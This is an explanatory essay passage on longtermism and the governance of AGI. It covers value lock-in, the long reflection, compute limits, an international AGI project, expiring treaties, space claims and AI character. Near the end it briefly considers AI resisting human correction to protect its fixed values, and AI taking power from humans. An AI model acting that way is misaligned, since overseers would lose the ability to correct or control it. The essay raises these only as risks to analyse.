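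Some longtermist writing has invited the charge. In his 2013 thesis, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in a 2019 draft that we could often begin comparing actions by ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, though they later removed the sentence.

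Money spent on the long-run future can leave less for poor people alive today. The $30 million that effective altruists put into OpenAI could have saved about 6,000 lives at $5,000 each. Longtermists can answer that they weigh all lives equally, whenever they are lived, and that many effective altruists also pay for malaria nets and vaccines. If their work prevented a permanent dictatorship, most of the people it helped would be neither rich nor powerful. This is a good answer if the work has a reasonable chance of success. When nobody can tell whether a project will do good or harm, saving the 6,000 lives is a much better use of the money.

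Longtermism's appeal to rich people is a reason to look for blind spots in it, but doesn't make it false. Many longtermists also fear concentrated power and have warned about AI-enabled coups. Trammell and Patel are alarmed about inequality, and Patel finds it weird that people have thought so little about it. But fearing a future oligarchy doesn't by itself help people who can't afford medicine now.

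### More likely, or more wrong?

Inequality could make it more likely that a few people steer the future. Rich owners can buy computing power, fund political campaigns and keep the best AI for themselves, and if their advantage compounds, they will have centuries to use it. The evidence is mixed. For a day, one company's founders and employees were richer than 45 million households, but five months earlier the company couldn't stop the American government from taking its best models off the market. Money can't yet buy a loyal army of robots, which would give the rich much more control.

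Such steering would be wrong even without inequality, because a perfectly equal society that voted to fix humanity's values forever would still be deciding for people who had no vote. Inequality adds a further wrong, because people who depend on the rich for food can't freely refuse what the rich propose, much as a hungry Russian couldn't freely refuse to sell his voucher.

The moral criticism does not depend on the forecast either. Someone may be sure that no billionaire will ever steer the far future and still object to spending money on the attempt while children die of malaria.

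## Should anyone fix the course, or should it be kept open?

People who accept that AI could let somebody settle humanity's long-run future still disagree about what to do. Some want to aim for an excellent future, some would put off the decision for as long as possible, and some would let competition determine which values prevail. Others would not build the technology that makes the question urgent. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can foresee and who, if anyone, has the authority to decide.

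### A small island

Most warnings about AI concern terrible futures. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we might lose even more by ending up with a mediocre one. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value. But he expects the future we then get to be less than 10% as good as it could be.

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, then removing every risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that best value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising their value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. MacAskill accepts that improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, and sees this as the strongest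 argument against his view.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low figure by comparing a near-best future to an uninhabited island. A ship is more likely to reach it if the island is large and close, if the crew navigate well, or if they can send out several boats. They define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

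They think the island may be small because a civilisation has to get many things right at once. Suppose there are ten challenges, including how to treat digital minds and how to share out space, and the value of the future is the product of ten scores between 0 and 1. A civilisation that scored 0.9 on every challenge would achieve only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what was possible. A single zero would make the future worthless, for instance if a free and prosperous society depended on billions of suffering digital slaves. But if we averaged the scores instead of multiplying them, the civilisation that scored 0.9 on everything would achieve 90%, and the island would be large. So the argument depends heavily on how the parts of a good future combine, which nobody knows.

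A future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible one could still be a good place to live. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Someone who would be content with that world has much less reason to take risks for a better one.

People may still hit a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people pursuing their own interests are unlikely to hit such a specific target by accident. Perhaps most people will eventually discover what is morally best and want to bring it about. If only a minority do, they might still get most of what they want through trade. Someone who only wants a comfortable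 life on Earth might gladly give up distant stars to someone who cares how they are used. However, the paper warns that threats could ruin such bargains. A ruthless group could threaten to create suffering unless the altruists met its demands.

People with good values may also fail to act on them together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on this cause 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. None of them will donate alone. But if they all gave a dollar, each would get progress they value at ten dollars. So a society could fall far short of its own ideals because it had no way to collect the money.

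One reader asked why anyone should aim at a target we will probably miss, when improving present conditions would do some good whatever happened. MacAskill answers that we shouldn't choose a target yet. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

### A place to stop and think

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Aiming for one is like climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, a sensible step before deciding where to go. A viatopia might have abundant resources, little risk of catastrophe and a way of making decisions in which better arguments tend to win.

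The best-known proposal for keeping the course open is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe. People would then debate what a flourishing society would be, perhaps for many centuries, before doing anything irreversible such as settling other star systems.

A thousand-year delay would lose little by longtermist standards, since it is only a millionth of a billion-year future. The risk of something going wrong in the meantime matters much more. If the arrangement had a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 10% chance of collapsing within the thousand years. Taking that risk would be worthwhile only if the debate left people wiser.

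Somebody would also have to stop impatient people from ending the debate early. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that we may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. For example, a society that wanted to keep listening to new arguments might have to forbid its majority from abolishing free speech.

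The paradox is less severe if the society fixes only how it makes decisions and leaves the decisions open, as ordinary constitutions largely do. But such rules still favour some values over others. Free speech, for example, helps a religion that spreads by persuasion more than one that survives by keeping its members away from outsiders. MacAskill wants a viatopia's structures to be hard to overturn, which is weaker than making them permanent. If AGI enforced the rules forever, nobody could correct a mistake in them.

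### Leaving values to competition

Robin Hanson thinks the institutions needed for a long reflection could cause the lock-in they are meant to prevent. MacAskill's book suggests, among other things, international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a central power able to limit competition between nations might itself freeze values. This is a serious problem because a body that could stop the strongest country from growing would have to be stronger than that country.

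Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge too, but guesses that central regulation would do so much faster. He doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they are sure their own values are best and fear that those values would lose.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds Hanson's view of history uncomfortable and draws a different conclusion from it. If values change mainly through competition and chance, he reasons, our descendants might come to want things we would still consider worthless after careful thought, so anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more influence over it.

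Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they were given, and that beings created to love suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad if they had thought about it enough. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, it would have been a mistake by his own standards for him to fix Greek values forever. But this supports changing values through good arguments, not through competition.

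Carlsmith doesn't want to lock in today's values, and he is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people. In his reply, he shows that leaving values alone isn't a safe default, but not that a regulator would do better, so Hanson's warning still applies to anyone who proposes one. Competition may also become more dangerous after AGI, because the winners might no longer need people.

### Closing the gates

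In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes avoiding the choice for now by not building superintelligence or AGI, which he defines as AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if its bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't understand what the company was doing.

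His plan relies on advanced computer chips, because only a few companies can make them. Governments would require AI chips to have built-in security features. For example, a chip that answers a coded message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because the message can't travel faster than light. A chip could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. At first, no AI system could use more than 10²⁷ calculations in total or 10²⁰ per second. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.

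The United States and China would each have to decide that they didn't want superintelligence. They could then agree on ways to check that neither was cheating. Aguirre doesn't intend the ban to last forever. He says people might later choose to build an AGI they could control, or even to let machines run the world, but only after a discussion that included everyone. His plan resembles the long reflection in this respect.

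The limits would be hard to maintain, as Aguirre acknowledges. The computing needed to reach a given performance at recognising images has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, regulators would have to lower the limits about 100-fold in five years to keep them equally strict. They would eventually have to control much smaller groups of chips. The plan is also harder to carry out now than when he published it in March 2025, because companies already sell autonomous agents.

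Whoever could switch off the world's AI chips would have enormous power, which is what Hanson fears. Aguirre concedes that the plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he prefers that to nationalising the AI itself. He suggests that several regulators could share control, so that a chip would need permission from more than one. At a 2026 conference, other researchers presented a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

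### Keeping power from a single ruler

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists less drastic steps, many of which could help even if somebody builds AGI. MacAskill warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

Preventing autocracy comes first, because a ruler nobody can remove could reverse everything else on the list. Besides checks on coups, MacAskill suggests communication tools that governments would struggle to censor and AI advisers that help citizens defend democracy. Democracies could also develop AI faster and protect it better, so that no autocracy came to dominate the world. This would not require any autocrat's consent, but it might intensify an arms race, and the winning democracy might itself become an autocracy once its leaders no longer needed workers or soldiers.

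MacAskill's own model can also be used to argue for the opposite policy. Suppose the future depends on ten decisions, each with an even chance of going right, and is worthless unless they all do. If ten people decide independently, the chance of success is 1 in 1,024. If one person decides everything, and is either right about all ten or wrong about all ten, the chance is 1 in 2. MacAskill acknowledges this but gives several reasons for caution, including that power may corrupt people who now mean well and that we may misjudge who would act responsibly. The example also assumes that someone who is right about space will be right about digital minds, which seems far too optimistic.

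MacAskill would rather no country built AGI alone. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training the most advanced AI outside the project.

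The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore veto anything, but would need the support of five of its eight partners to make a major decision. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them.

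The project's success could backfire. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first group to build AGI might become the world's government in practice, because its board would decide whom a superintelligence obeyed.

Most of humanity would also have little or no say in the project. The paper plays this down by counting how many times larger each step makes the group of people represented. Replacing one ruler with 100 million voters multiplies the group by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to measure the diversity of moral views, but people in India or Nigeria would have no more votes than under a dictator unless their governments joined. MacAskill presents both proposals as work in progress that he doesn't plan to take further.

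### Agreements that expire

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Similarly, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them, so that later generations are free to choose differently. He wants this especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems.

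Expiry dates can also make an agreement easier to reach. Intelsat began under interim terms, and countries started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The fact that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. The AGI project's interim terms would end five years after AGI arrived or in 2045, whichever came first.

But a lot could change in the five years after AGI. If a country started with a quarter of the world's output and its economy doubled relative to everyone else's each year, it would produce 91% of the total by the time the renegotiation began, and its partners would have little to bargain with. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing, which might bring the renegotiation forward if change was very fast.

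Some rules should not expire. If a ban on AI-enabled coups lapsed on a known date, anyone planning a coup would know when to act. Expiry dates therefore don't remove the lock-in paradox, because someone still has to decide which rules should be permanent.

### Leaving space unclaimed

A delay might matter most in space, where early claims could last indefinitely. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. Forethought suggests restrictions on large claims, to take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. New treaties could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Diplomats might accept this fairly easily today, since few expect anyone to make the trip soon.

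American consent would matter most. A November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States would therefore have to hold back even though it had the most to gain from claiming space. It might do so as part of a wider bargain with China, but it could also use a supposed delay to keep its rivals on the ground while it continued building.

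The trigger might also come too late. If the space economy doubled every six months after reaching 1%, it would overtake an unchanged Earth economy in just over three years. Negotiators would probably need to prepare the rules beforehand.

### Buying time

Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for these decisions. MacAskill thinks American and Chinese leaders might both want this, because those already in power have a lot to lose from upheaval. He also argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous fortune is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

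Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose each gains 3 units a year while both go slowly. A country that cheats gets 5 units in the first year, but then both start racing and get 1 unit a year each. If p is the chance each year that the contest continues for another year, going slowly is the better choice when

$$\frac{3}{1-p}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which works out as p ≥ 1/2. MacAskill expects spies to discover cheating quickly, so the two countries would have many chances to punish each other. But if a single year's head start could decide everything, the contest would probably end there and cheating would pay.

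Chip factories and power stations are easier to limit than software. A power station takes years to build and everyone can see it, while a company could run better algorithms on chips it already had. MacAskill also suggests that the leading country could build up a long lead and then slow down. But it would have to race first, and its leaders might not want to slow down once they were far ahead.

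In January 2026 he proposed a shorter pause. The United States would promise in advance to stop developing the most advanced AI for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was starting. Other countries that paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, space, new weapons and the rights of digital minds.

A month is very little time for that agenda, though the delegates would have AI to help them and could agree to extend the pause. Pausing would also give rivals a month to steal the leader's models. If the panel raised the alarm too early, governments might ignore the next warning.

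### Advisers with a conscience

Developers could also shape how AI systems behave when people ask them for help with these decisions. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) say that working out how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI should be is among the most valuable things anyone can do today. MacAskill compares an AI to a president's advisers, who sometimes tell the president that a plan is wrong if they are good advisers, but help to carry it out if they are cronies.

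Ideally, he wants AI to want whatever is actually good while remaining unsure what that is. An AI with a slightly wrong way of thinking about ethics might eventually correct itself, but one with slightly wrong fixed values would probably try to protect them. If AI did take power from humans, an AI with good character might still leave people a flourishing society on Earth.

Building morally uncertain AI doesn't require a treaty, because a few companies already decide how the most widely used models behave. That makes it the easiest of the proposals to start on, but it also gives those companies more influence over everyone else. MacAskill doubts they will do it, since they want predictable products that don't cause controversy.

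The main danger is that an AI with strong moral views might resist people who tried to correct it. Putting human oversight first, as Anthropic's constitution does, lowers that risk but leaves the AI open to correction by a bad ruler.

### Could rivals agree on a direction?

Any attempt to choose a better future faces the objection that the United States, China and Russia may not agree on whose values should shape it, or even on how to decide. They are much more likely to agree not to destroy the world, because all three would lose from its destruction. This is a good reason for diplomats to start with preventing extinction, whatever they think of MacAskill's calculation.

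Suppose an American-led future is worth 10 to the United States and 2 to China, a Chinese-led one is worth the reverse, and extinction is worth nothing to either. Both countries would sign a treaty against extinction. They might also accept a compromise worth 7 to each if they thought they were evenly matched, since racing would then be worth an average of only 6 to each. But if both believed the Americans had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth 8.4 to the United States, and it would refuse the compromise.

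Agreements to delay avoid some of this difficulty because neither side has to accept the other's values. But whoever is ahead has more to lose from a delay. China's leaders might agree to leave distant stars unclaimed for fifty years, but they would be very unlikely to accept communication tools designed to defeat their own censors.

An agreement on humanity's long-run direction therefore has its best chance before anyone knows who will win, which is also when governments have the least reason to believe they need one.
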